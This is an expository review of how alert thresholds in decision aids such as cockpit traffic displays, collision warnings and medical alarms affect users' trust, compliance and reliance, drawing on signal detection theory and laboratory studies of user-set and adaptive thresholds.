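# Alert thresholds that users set or that adapt to them: effects on trust and use

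## What an alert threshold does, and how errors affect trust and use

An alert threshold is the value that a measurement or estimated probability must exceed before a decision aid issues an alert. Many aids in cars, hospitals and aircraft use one. For example, a cockpit traffic display shows a pilot the aircraft nearby, and its software projects their paths and gives an alert when it predicts that one will pass within 3 miles. Colcombe (2006) points out in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into a Multi-Task Situations* that wind shifts, turbulence and deliberate course changes can make the prediction wrong, and that it gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches. Because the prediction is uncertain, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the alert sounds. If weak evidence is enough, the pilot is warned of nearly every dangerous approach but also of many harmless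 ones. Requiring stronger evidence reduces the needless alerts, but the pilot will sometimes get no warning of an aircraft that is too close.

Designers usually set the alert threshold once for all users, but it can instead vary from user to user. Whether varying it is worthwhile depends on how an aid's errors affect the people who use it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling events from non-events under uncertainty. A hit is an alert for a real event. A miss is an event that gets no alert, and a false alarm is an alert when there is no event. The hit rate is the share of real events that get an alert, and the base rate is the share of all cases the aid examines in which the event occurs. Unlike false alarms, nuisance alerts are technically correct, but the user finds them unnecessary or badly timed, as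 when the pilot has already been watching the other aircraft for a minute.

Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the aid separates events from non-events, regardless of its threshold. Suppose the aid's measurements follow one bell curve for non-events and another, equally wide but shifted upwards, for events. Then d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the aid does no better than chance. The threshold is a cutoff across both curves, and moving it changes which errors the aid makes but not the curves themselves.

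The number that matters most to somebody who has just heard an alert is the positive predictive value, the probability that an event is present, given an alert:

positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

In this example, an aid with d′ = 2 screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events. The threshold t is measured in standard deviations above the mean of the non-events, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The hit rate is 1 − Φ(t − 2) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t). At t = 1, these are 84.1 and 15.9 per cent. Multiplying the hit rate by the 100 events and the false-alarm rate by the 9,900 non-events gives the first row below.

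| Threshold t | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | about 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 | about 18% |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 13 | about 54% |

Additional hits get more expensive as the threshold comes down. Going from t = 3 to t = 2 gains 34 hits at the price of about 6 false alarms each. Going on to t = 1 gains another 34, and now each costs about 39. (There is a formula for the point at which the price stops being worth paying, which needs the base rate and the relative cost of the two errors.)

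The low predictive values come mostly from the base rate. If half of the 10,000 cases were events, the same aid at t = 1 would have a predictive value of 84 per cent, with the same d′ and hit rate. This matters when reading laboratory results, because experimenters often make about half of all cases real events to collect enough data.

At all three thresholds, more than 99 per cent of the cases without an alert are non-events, even at t = 3, where the aid misses most of the events. Someone who works through all 10,000 cases at t = 1 gets 1,655 alerts, nearly all of them false, and 16 misses among the 8,345 cases without an alert. A user who judges the aid by day-to-day experience will therefore know a lot about its false alarms and very little about its misses.

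Only a better aid reduces both errors at once. With d′ = 3 and t = 2, the 225 false alarms would come with 84 hits instead of 50. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on how people depend on alerting aids, describes a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon of 35 results from 20 studies. They put the break-even point at about 70 per cent correct. People with a less accurate aid did worse than people with no aid.

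### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two responses to an alerting aid. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is taking the absence of one to mean that nothing is wrong.

False alarms should reduce compliance because they make users doubt that an alert is real. A user who learns from experience should therefore answer alerts more slowly or not at all. Misses should reduce reliance because they make users doubt that silence means there is no event. (The probability that there is no event, given no alert, is the negative predictive value.) After misses, the user should look more often at the raw data, such as the gauge or the traffic map, while the aid is silent. Because looking takes attention away from whatever else the person is doing, experimenters often give participants a second task and infer reliance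 from how well they do it.

The prediction is about half right. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested it with aids designed to make only one kind of error. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. There were 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group had an aid that gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and a fourth had an aid that missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. Both faulty aids were thus right on 60 per cent of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

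The results with the miss-prone aid matched the theory. It rarely sounded, but when it did, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), so the misses did not affect compliance. Their tracking was worse, which fits a loss of reliance. With the false-alarm-prone aid, students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, which also fits the theory.

The students knew that this aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the next alert. Instead, they tracked significantly worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, as if they were still checking. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid at all (their own d′ was 2.04, against 3.03). Each condition had only eight students, and the difference in tracking error between the two faulty aids (243 against 182) was not statistically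 significant, so the evidence that false alarms harm the second task more than misses do is weak. There is better evidence that false alarms do some harm to that task, where the theory predicts none.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms reduce trust in an aid's silence because people form one general judgment of its reliability and apply it to everything the aid does. A false alarm is immediately obvious and irritating, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed. They also suggest that frequent sounds may simply be disruptive. A rival explanation is that reliance itself is fragile, because people fear overlooking something important and return to the raw data at any sign of unreliability.

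Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), tried to separate these accounts. Seventy-two students saw a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and judged whether it contained a 3, with advice from an aid. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and could see the grid again for three seconds if they gave up 2 points. The false-alarm-prone aid had a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a negative predictive value of 0.8. The miss-prone aid had values of 0.8 and 0.6, and a neutral aid had 0.8 for both. Wiczorek and Meyer told half of the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the rest that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

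In the cancer version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid often paid to re-check, whether or not it had given an alert. In the tissue version they did so much less, and the spillover disappeared. Students with the neutral aid re-checked "no target" indications more than "target" ones although both were equally accurate, which Wiczorek and Meyer take as a sign that fear of missing a target drives re-checking. The statistical evidence is weaker than this account suggests. The tests confirmed that the cancer framing raised re-checking mainly with the false-alarm-prone aid, but they showed no significant interaction between type of aid and type of indication, the pattern the theory is about.

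Many studies show that people's responses to an alert system depend on how reliable it is. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that unchecked compliance rises with positive predictive value (slope 0.74) and unchecked reliance rises with negative predictive value (slope 0.89). Checking falls as either value rises. It seems to fall more steeply with negative predictive value (−0.90) than with positive predictive value (−0.52), though that difference was only marginal (p = 0.08). It seems fair to treat compliance and reliance as distinct but not fully independent responses, mainly because false alarms also affect reliance.

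### The cry-wolf effect and disuse

Researchers call the loss of compliance after repeated false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. It is often milder than ignoring the alarm altogether. The students whom Dixon and colleagues gave the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms but only 35 per cent of its false ones, so they could not have been ignoring it. They were slow to respond because they were checking whether the alarms were true.

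Whether people check an alarm or ignore it depends a good deal on how hard it is to check. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek in a simulated chemical plant. Participants who could not verify alarms ignored many of them when the predictive value was low. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even when looking took more effort. When the competing task became heavier, they went back to ignoring alarms. A threshold that people respond to with careful checking on a quiet shift could therefore produce a cry-wolf effect when they are busy.

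A more extreme response is disuse, which means ignoring an aid or switching it off although it would help. The term comes from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and automation* (1997), which contrasts it with misuse, or relying on automation too much. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute the false alarms to designers who forget the base rate when they trade them against misses. This is an easy mistake to make. In the example of 10,000 cases, the aid catches 84 per cent of events, which sounds excellent on a specification sheet, but 19 out of 20 of its alerts are wrong.

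Under that definition, ignoring alerts is disuse only if using them would help. If checking an alert takes a minute and missing an event wastes ten, ignoring alerts with a predictive value of 5 per cent is sensible, and the threshold is at fault. If missing an event would kill someone, the same behaviour is disuse. Switching the aid off, as some drivers do with warnings in their cars, removes every hit along with the false alarms.

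Trust is the user's belief that the aid will help. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and it need not match what the user does. A nurse may trust a monitor but be too busy to answer it, and a pilot may distrust an alert but check it every time because a glance takes little effort. Much of the literature on alarm errors discusses trust but reports only response times and accuracy. Dixon and colleagues, for example, describe effects on "operator trust" in an experiment that reports no questionnaire, so their results measure use, and any conclusion about trust is an inference.

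### An experiment in which more false alarms helped

The best-known evidence against raising alert thresholds comes from an experiment with the cockpit display described at the start. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor inside a target with the left hand, as a stand-in for flying, while a new aircraft appeared on the traffic display every 10 seconds. The pilots clicked on any aircraft that they expected to come within 3 miles. Each condition lasted about 14 minutes and contained 80 aircraft, roughly half of them real conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe told the pilots to give tracking slightly more priority than traffic, and warned them that the alert could both miss conflicts and give false alarms.

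Twelve pilots worked with a neutral threshold, at which the simple on-off alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Twelve others worked with a lower threshold, which produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The aid's discriminability was nearly the same in both cases (d′ of 1.33 and 1.54). Wickens and Colcombe call the neutral setting "miss-prone", but it is so only relative to the lower threshold.

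Pilots with the lower threshold did better at both tasks. Their own d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for pilots with the neutral threshold, and their tracking error was 245, compared with 274. There was a small cry-wolf effect, with slower responses under the lower threshold when tracking was easy, but response times did not differ overall. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a ratio of four false alarms to one miss can be justified because designers generally regard misses as the more serious error.

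The direction of this result is plausible and agrees with other work. Colcombe cites a driving-simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which early collision warnings, which in practice imply a low threshold, cut collisions by 80 per cent compared with no warning and were clearly more effective than late ones. The size of the gain in detection is harder to believe. The aid barely improved, yet the pilots' discriminability nearly doubled, and Wickens and Colcombe say that this remains unexplained. They tested the two thresholds in separate experiments with different people, only twelve pilots in each, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

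Eye-movement data also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. If fewer misses had made pilots more willing to rely on the aid's silence, they should have spent less time looking at the traffic display. Colcombe's dissertation, which describes the same two experiments more fully, reports that pilots spent about 53 per cent of the time looking at the tracking task and 28 per cent at the traffic, whatever the threshold. Response times to conflicts that the aid missed are inconclusive, because the 2007 article reports higher reliance with the lower threshold in its results section but lower reliance in its discussion section.

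The base rate also matters. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, half of all aircraft were on a conflicting path, so even with the lower threshold the predictive value was 0.70 and most alerts were real. They warn against applying the result to systems where events are rare and the predictive value falls well below 0.50, because the cry-wolf effect might no longer be minor. This caution also partly reconciles their result with the harm that Dixon and colleagues found. In Dixon and colleagues' study, 32 of the 40 trials without a failure produced a false alarm, and the predictive value was 0.56. Some excess of false alarms over misses can therefore help users, but a large excess can leave them worse off than with no aid. Nobody has located the turning point, which presumably depends on the base rate and how busy the user is.

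The cockpit experiments also bear on giving users more say. In half of the sessions the alert had three levels, with an amber "maybe" between silence and red. This in effect gave pilots two thresholds to choose between each time. The amber level was meant to let them put off doubtful cases so that their flying would not suffer. They did respond more slowly to amber alerts than to red ones, but deciding what to do about an amber alert is itself work, and their tracking did not improve. With the neutral threshold it got worse (an error of 282, against 265 for the on-off alert).

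### Three ways to set a threshold

If the right threshold depends on a user's workload, how easily they can check an alert, and how serious a miss would be, a single setting will suit some users badly. There are three ways to vary the threshold.

A user-set threshold can be changed by the person who receives the alerts, as when a driver chooses between an early and a late collision warning. This lets users apply knowledge of their own situation that no designer has. But users also see a biased sample of the aid's errors. In the example above, they see many false alarms and almost no misses.

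A fitted threshold is set in advance for a particular user by a designer, employer or experimenter, based on a measurement such as the user's reaction time or skill at the task without help. This avoids asking people to judge rare events from memory, but it doesn't account for anything that changes after the measurement.

An adaptive threshold changes during use, based on what the machine observes about the user or the situation. For example, a monitor might raise its threshold after a user dismisses several alerts in a row. An adaptive threshold can respond to a change in workload that a fitted threshold would ignore. But a user may dismiss an alert either because it was useless or because they were too busy to deal with a real event. If the machine treats the second case like the first, it will give fewer alerts while real events are happening.

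None of these thresholds changes d′, so none makes the aid better at telling events from non-events. The case for them rests on two claims. The first is that they improve decisions, because each person gets a mix of errors that fits their circumstances and the harm each error does, or pays better attention to the alerts that remain. The second is that they sustain trust and use, so people keep consulting an aid they would otherwise have ignored or switched off. Either claim could be true without the other. A user who raises the threshold until the aid hardly ever sounds may be much happier with it but miss more events, while a threshold that is ideal in theory doesn't help someone who has turned the aid off.

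## Theory: when one threshold cannot suit everyone, and when users can choose well

Misses and false alarms harm some users more than others. Signal detection theory lets us calculate how much users lose by sharing one threshold despite these differences, and how much each would lose by choosing their own threshold badly.

### The best threshold for an aid on its own

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more probable a measurement is when there is an event than when there is none. In the bell-curve model a higher measurement always has a higher β, so a threshold on one is also a threshold on the other. The threshold with the best average outcome is the one at which

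β* = (1 − p)/p × (value of correct rejection − value of false alarm) / (value of hit − value of miss)

Here p is the base rate of events, and a correct rejection means giving no alert when there is no event. The first factor raises the threshold when events are rare. The second raises it when false alarms are harmful and lowers it when misses are harmful.

The formula follows from the fact that, as the threshold is lowered, each additional hit comes with more false alarms. At a threshold with ratio β, one more hit comes with (1 − p)/(pβ) more false alarms. If a miss is 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth lowering the threshold until the next hit would come with 2.4 more false alarms.

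In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) applied the formula to a simulated factory. In one condition, 15 per cent of products were faulty, the penalty was 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and correct decisions earned nothing. The first factor is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, and the second is 50/120, or 0.42. Multiplying them gives β* = 2.36, whose natural logarithm is about 0.9. Swapping the two penalties raises the second factor to 2.4 and β* to 13.6, whose logarithm is about 2.6.

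For an aid with d′ = 2, these values correspond to thresholds of 1.43 and 2.31 standard deviations above the mean of the non-events. The table shows how each would perform on 10,000 products, 1,500 of them faulty. The middle row shows the threshold that produces the most correct decisions, which makes it the best one when both errors are equally bad.

| Threshold t | Misses | False alarms | Loss per product if a miss costs 120 and a false alarm 50 | Loss per product if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 120 |
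|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 426 | 650 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| 1.87 | 671 | 263 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| 2.31 | 930 | 90 | 11.6 | 5.7 |

If both users have to accept the middle setting, one loses 12 per cent more than with the ideal threshold and the other 14 per cent more. If each gets the threshold that suits the other, they lose 39 and 73 per cent more. On these figures a personal threshold is worth having, but a sensible compromise gives most of the benefit, and a badly chosen personal threshold is much worse than the compromise. The case for personal thresholds gets stronger if users differ more than they do here in their base rates or in how much they lose from each kind of error.

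The formula needs a price for each error, and people often can't give one. An alternative is to ask how many false alarms they will put up with, and then to use the lowest threshold that stays within that budget. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) takes this approach for a driving aid that uses sound to detect hazards hidden from view. A budget has to be in units that people can picture, though. Allowing false alarms in 1 per cent of the time windows without a hazard sounds strict, but it led to 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, or nearly one a minute. (That rate is itself rough, because it comes from about six alarms in six minutes of recordings.)

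### The aid and its user together

All of this treats the alert as the final decision, but usually a person decides and the alert only influences them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the alerting aid as two detectors that receive noisy, partly overlapping information. They found that designers' usual practice of choosing the threshold that gives the aid the best hit and false-alarm rates does not give the best performance for the pair. Performance depended heavily on how the aid's threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, illustrate the point with a smoke alarm that responds to the faintest smoke in order to save lives. If it goes off so often that people start to ignore it, more of them may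 die than with a less sensitive alarm.

The effect can be large even if nobody becomes cynical about alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 100 events, the formula gives t = 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The aid then gives 1,655 alerts, 84 of them real. An operator who has time to check only 275 alerts, and can't tell beforehand which are real, will find about 14 events. At t = 2 the aid catches only 50 events, but it gives just 275 alerts, so she can check them all and find all 50. A colleague with six times as much time would do better with t = 1. This is why Sorkin and Woods recommend tuning the aid to the operator's workload, and they expect large gains from doing so.

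The threshold should not always go up once a person is involved. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did better with the lower threshold, though most of their alerts were real. According to the theory, the aid's own error rates don't determine where the threshold should be.

Users also have their own evidence about each case. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) shows how they should combine it with the aid's output. They should apply the same formula to their own evidence, but replace the base rate with the probability of an event given the aid's output. An alert therefore lowers the strength of evidence they need to conclude that there is an event, and the absence of an alert raises it.

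In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the user and the aid each have a d′ of 1, a false alarm costs half as much as a miss, and events are as common as non-events. On a scale whose zero lies midway between the two bell curves, the user's cutoff should be −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when the aid is silent. Moving the aid's threshold changes how much evidence an alert or a silence provides, so both of the user's aided cutoffs should move too. To get the best result, a designer has to solve for the aid's threshold and these two cutoffs together.

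Meyer and Kuchar also calculate the highest combined d′ that any choice of thresholds allows. A user and an aid with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. The same user reaches only 1.08 with a poor aid (d′ = 0.5), and 2.06 with a very good one (d′ = 2), which is barely better than the aid alone. So when the user and the aid differ greatly in ability, adjusting the threshold can't make the pair much better than its better member at telling events from non-events.

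These are upper limits because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the user and the aid have independent information, which they usually don't. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) report an experiment on alarms and human monitors. The human and the alarm together got worse at detecting abnormal states as their information overlapped more, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

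Real users also don't shift their cutoffs as the theory prescribes. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. They also adjusted too little to base rates and costs, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". A threshold that is ideal for a rational user may therefore be wrong for a real one. Meyer and Kuchar also leave workload out of their calculation, so it can't be used to determine how often an aid should interrupt a busy person. An aid that adds little accuracy might still be worth having if it saves the user effort.

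### Novices and experts

Skill is an obvious reason to give users different thresholds, but it is hard to say whether more skilled users should get a more or less sensitive one. Gadala and colleagues present two opposing arguments about a collision warning with two sensitivity settings.

Designers could argue either way about whether novice or expert drivers should get more alerts. One might reason that novices often overlook danger and so need the sensitive setting, while experts notice most dangers without help and would only get tired of the extra false alarms or learn to ignore the warning. Another might reason that novices should get fewer alerts because they overreact to false alarms, for instance by braking suddenly, while experts dismiss them easily.

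Both arguments rest on effects that researchers have observed, so the question is which effect is larger. That depends on circumstances such as how often obstacles are hard to see and how often a false alarm makes someone brake hard, and it can change with the weather. In the rain, an expert sees less and may benefit from more alerts, while a novice's sudden braking is more dangerous on a slippery road. The settings that suited the two drivers in summer might then need to be swapped in winter.

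Another argument for giving experts the lower threshold is that the aid's misses may mislead them. Gadala and colleagues suggest, from earlier work by their group, that a skilled user who half-notices a difficult target may hesitate and then dismiss it because the aid gave no alert. A less skilled user would have overlooked the target anyway, so the aid's miss does them no harm. If this is common, misses harm experts more than novices.

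I don't think reasoning alone can decide between these accounts. Gadala and colleagues concluded the same, and tested the idea with a spell-checker without predicting which group would benefit from which setting.

Reaction time is a simpler case. Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calculate collision-warning thresholds for drivers who take 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds to respond. At 60 miles an hour a car covers about 40 metres in 1.5 seconds and 80 metres in 3, so the slower driver needs the alert 40 metres sooner. The earlier alert gives that driver the same protection but also more unnecessary alerts, because the other car may turn off or speed up before the driver has to do anything.

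Jones and Hansman's solution was to give every driver two thresholds, one for a mild early alert and one for a more serious later alert. In a driving simulator, drivers with these alerts avoided hazards more successfully than drivers who got no early alert, and they reported high trust in the system. The benefit may have come from the earlier warning rather than from having two stages. Still, this is an alternative to personal thresholds, because nobody has to know in advance which drivers react slowly.

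### Why better operators receive worse warnings

A user's skill also changes the base rate. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, point out that in many systems the operator's actions determine how often there is anything to warn about. Good operators prevent most problems, so a larger share of the alerts they receive are false.

Suppose two operators each run identical machines with identical warning systems for 1,000 hours. The first lets 50 faults develop and the second only 10. Each system detects 90 per cent of faults and gives about 45 false alarms. The first operator gets 45 true alerts and 45 false ones, a predictive value of 50 per cent. The second gets 9 true alerts and 45 false ones, a predictive value of 17 per cent. The better operator therefore has much more reason to find the same system useless. Meyer and Bitan also demonstrated this effect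 in an experiment with a process-control task.

Alerts are less informative for experienced staff than for new staff, so if experienced staff answer them less readily, a manager might mistake their lower trust for overconfidence. For the same reason, an aid's predictive value for an average user is a poor guide to what a particular user will experience.

The formula implies that the better operator should have a higher threshold, other things being equal. With 50 faults in 1,000 hours, the odds against a fault in any given hour are 19 to 1. With 10 faults they are 99 to 1, so β* is about five times as high. This is a reason to give experts fewer alerts, separate from cry-wolf effects. But it assumes that the faults an expert fails to prevent are no harder to notice and no more harmful than the others, and both assumptions may well be false. A fitted threshold also becomes outdated if the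 user is still learning, because improvement lowers the base rate that the designer used to choose it.

### What a user needs to know to choose well

The obvious way to deal with these differences is to let users set the threshold themselves. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) argue that this control benefits users only if they have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. They note that the right threshold is hard to determine, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and that the information needed to choose it is hard to collect.

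In the earlier factory example, a miss loses 120 points and a false alarm loses 50. A user who finds false alarms so irritating that they count each one double will raise the threshold from 1.43 to about 1.78. Misses then rise from 426 to 617, but the total loss rises by only 8 per cent because the user also avoids half of the false alarms. A moderate dislike of false alarms therefore does little harm when the two errors are similarly harmful. It is a more serious problem when a miss can kill someone, because the additional misses then outweigh everything else.

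The information problem seems to me more fundamental. The formula requires the base rate and the costs. To translate β* into a dial setting, the user also needs to know how the hit and false-alarm rates change from one setting to the next. A user may know the costs very well but not the hit rates, because many misses go unnoticed.

Even a user who eventually learns of every event would need a great many of them. Suppose that one setting catches 90 per cent of events and another catches 80 per cent. With a conventional test (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), the number of events needed at each setting is

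(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

or about 200. If 1 per cent of cases are events, that means 20,000 cases at each setting. A driver who gets into one real near-collision a month would have to spend more than 16 years with each setting to find out.

After 20 events at each setting, the standard error of the difference is 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. It can be reasonable for users to act on evidence that would fail a significance test, but this evidence is too weak to help them much. They already know that the lower threshold catches more events. To weigh the extra events against the false alarms, they need to know how many more it catches, and 20 events at each setting are too few to estimate that.

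False alarms are much easier to learn about than misses. Take the aid with d′ = 2 again, and compare t = 1 with t = 2 when 1 per cent of cases are events. By the same test, the difference in false-alarm rates (16 against 2 per cent) shows up after about 70 cases at each setting. The difference in hit rates (84 against 50 per cent) is larger, but it takes about 26 events, and therefore about 2,600 cases, to show up. For most of that time, the user has good evidence that raising the threshold makes the aid less annoying and almost no evidence that it also makes the aid miss more events. Even an unbiased user who learned only from experience would be tempted to raise it too far.

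Users can choose a setting much more easily where events are common and they soon learn whether each one really occurred. An inspector in a factory with 15 per cent faulty products, who gets the result of a later test on each one, would see 200 faults in about 1,300 products. A manufacturer could also tell users how each setting performs. With records from 1,000 drivers who each have one near-collision a month, it would collect 1,000 events in a month, provided that it can recognise them in the data. It could then display the predictive values for each position of the dial, the information that brought people closest to the best setting in Botzer and colleagues' experiments.

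Sometimes users don't need to set the threshold, because the machine can measure whatever makes it wrong. Normal heart rates are faster in smaller children, so one alarm limit for a whole children's ward gives excessive alarms for some patients. According to Gadala and colleagues, Meyer and Sheridan suggest that an alarm in neonatal intensive care could adjust its own threshold as the baby gains weight. Adapting to weight is easy because the weight and its effect are both known, whereas a user's skill or fatigue is much harder to measure.

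### Who is responsible for the setting

Gadala and colleagues, again citing Meyer and Sheridan, note that adjustable thresholds also let organisations pass responsibility for certain failures on to users. If a monitor with an adjustable limit stays silent while a patient deteriorates, the manufacturer can point out that the nurse chose the limit. Companies already sell some adjustable aids without guidelines for choosing a setting, and it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice whose consequences they had no way of learning.

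The main reply is that users know things that a designer can't about how much each error matters. Botzer and colleagues describe a cook making a stir-fry who wants a less sensitive smoke alarm for the moment, and a quality-control team that wants to catch more faults than usual because the company has recently shipped damaged products and can't risk another embarrassment. No designer could anticipate either situation when choosing a factory setting. This convinces me that users should be able to say how much each error matters, but it is a weaker argument for leaving them to work out the error rates. The cook knows exactly how much a false alarm would bother him this evening, but he will probably never see enough fires to learn what the higher threshold does to the hit rate.

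The reply also assumes that the user bears the consequences of both false alarms and misses. Meyer and Kuchar make this assumption explicit in their model, where the operator's payoffs are identical to those of the whole system. Often the two differ. False alarms take up a clinician's time, while the patient suffers most from a miss. The clinician may then choose a threshold that suits them but is too high for the patient.

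A similar tension appears in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), where eight specialists used an aid to mark brief awakenings, called arousals, in sleep recordings. The designers had chosen a low threshold. Three specialists thought it appropriate, four wanted it higher and one wanted it lower. One of those who wanted fewer alerts explained that adding a few missed arousals by hand was quicker than deleting many false ones. That makes sense for the specialist's workload, but whether a higher threshold is also good for the patient depends on how many of the arousals missed by the aid the specialist finds.

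When several people share a device, one person's choice of settings affects the next user. Har-El's *Subclause 6.5.3*, a commentary on a safety standard for alarms in medical equipment, distinguishes between alarm settings chosen by the manufacturer, the hospital and the individual operator. According to the standard's rationale, letting operators change stored settings can be hazardous when somebody else takes over the equipment, as at a change of shift. The new nurse may take silence to mean that the patient is within the usual limits when a colleague has widened them. Under the same rationale, manufacturers should set default limits wide enough to avoid unnecessary alarms but narrow enough to reveal danger. Har-El objects that there is no guidance on how to find such limits, and proposes that manufacturers supply statistics on normal and critical values so that hospitals can choose their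 own balance between unnecessary alarms and missed danger.

Users may also not want to set the threshold entirely by themselves. Five of the eight sleep specialists disliked their assigned threshold, but six opposed having a slider to change it. The study suggests offering two or three vetted presets instead. Specialists could then choose a preset based on how much time they have and how serious a miss would be, while someone with enough recordings to measure the error rates would select which presets to offer.

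## Laboratory experiments in which users set the threshold

Laboratory experimenters can make it easy to choose a threshold by using frequent events, stating the costs and giving immediate feedback. Their results therefore probably make user-set thresholds look better than they would in most real uses.

Botzer and colleagues credit the pioneering experiment to Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, who published *An empirical study of adaptive warnings* in 1998. Some participants in an event-detection task adjusted the warning threshold themselves, while for the others a computer kept it at its best value. The two groups performed almost equally well. But about 30 per cent of the time, participants who adjusted the threshold moved it away from the setting that would have maximised their expected payoff.

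Both findings can be true because losses rise slowly near the best threshold, as in the earlier factory example. People who make small adjustments around a good setting can therefore move it in the wrong direction quite often and lose very little. The near-equal performance suggests that an automatic threshold offered little benefit in that task, but it is weak evidence that people knew how to choose a threshold.

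### Setting a threshold in a simulated factory

Botzer and colleagues looked more closely at which thresholds people choose. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students decided whether to produce or discard simulated products. Their only evidence was a coloured cue, which was red if the measured density of the raw material exceeded the threshold and green if it didn't. The students set the threshold by clicking on a bar that ran from −4 to 4 in units of ln β, with the neutral setting at zero. Settings further to the right made red cues rarer.

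After a practice batch, each student worked through four batches of 40 products and could move the threshold after every 10. The batches combined two fault probabilities (0.15 and 0.85) with the two penalty schemes from the earlier example, which deducted 120 points for one kind of error and 50 for the other. The best ln β was 0.9 or 2.6 when faults were rare and −2.6 or −0.9 when they were common. The lower value in each pair applied when misses carried the larger penalty.

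All students saw the fault probability and the costs on the screen, and after each decision they saw whether it was right and how many points they had lost. While trying out settings, one group also saw the predictive values of each setting, meaning how likely a red cue and a green cue were to be correct. Another saw the diagnostic values, which are the hit rate and the share of intact products that get a green cue. A third saw neither.

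On average, students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. The mean ln β was 1.19 when faults were rare and −0.72 when they were common, a shift of 1.9, compared with an optimal shift of 3.5. Between the two cost schemes, the mean shifted by less than 0.5, compared with an optimal shift of about 1.7. But there were large differences between the groups.

| Group | Rise in ln β when faults were rare instead of common | Rise in ln β when false alarms cost more instead of misses | Points lost per product |
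|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings, cue always followed | 3.5 | 1.7 | about 4.9 |
| Predictive values shown | 3.6 | 0.2 | 8.67 |
| Diagnostic values shown | 1.2 | 0.8 | 9.87 |
| Neither shown | about 0.9 | about 0.4 | 11.75 |

(The shifts for the group with neither display follow from the overall averages and the other two groups. The loss with the best settings is a calculation for an aid with d′ = 2.5, which matches the hit rates that Botzer and colleagues report.)

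Students who saw predictive values responded almost perfectly to the fault probability and hardly at all to the costs. They also lost the fewest points, but they did significantly better only than the group with neither display. The difference between 8.67 and 9.87 could be due to chance.

Someone with no aid, and so no evidence about individual products, would do best to produce everything when faults are rare and discard everything when they are common. This policy gets 15 per cent of decisions wrong. It loses 18 points per product if the penalty for each error is 120 points and 7.5 if it is 50, or 12.75 on average. The aid, which classified almost nine products in ten correctly at its neutral setting, could therefore have saved nearly 8 points per product. Students who saw predictive values got about half of that saving, and students who saw neither display got about an eighth.

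If every student in the predictive-values group had used the group's average setting for each batch and always followed the cue, they would have lost about 5.5 points per product instead of 8.67, so the average settings were not the main problem. But individual settings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 units of ln β across the three groups. In the batch with rare faults and heavily penalized misses, setting the threshold 2 units too high raises the loss from 5.6 points to 8.6, and setting it 2 units too low raises the loss to 9.9. A few students made even larger errors. Botzer and colleagues excluded three who had left the threshold at one end of the scale for an entire batch, because they judged that these students weren't taking the task seriously.

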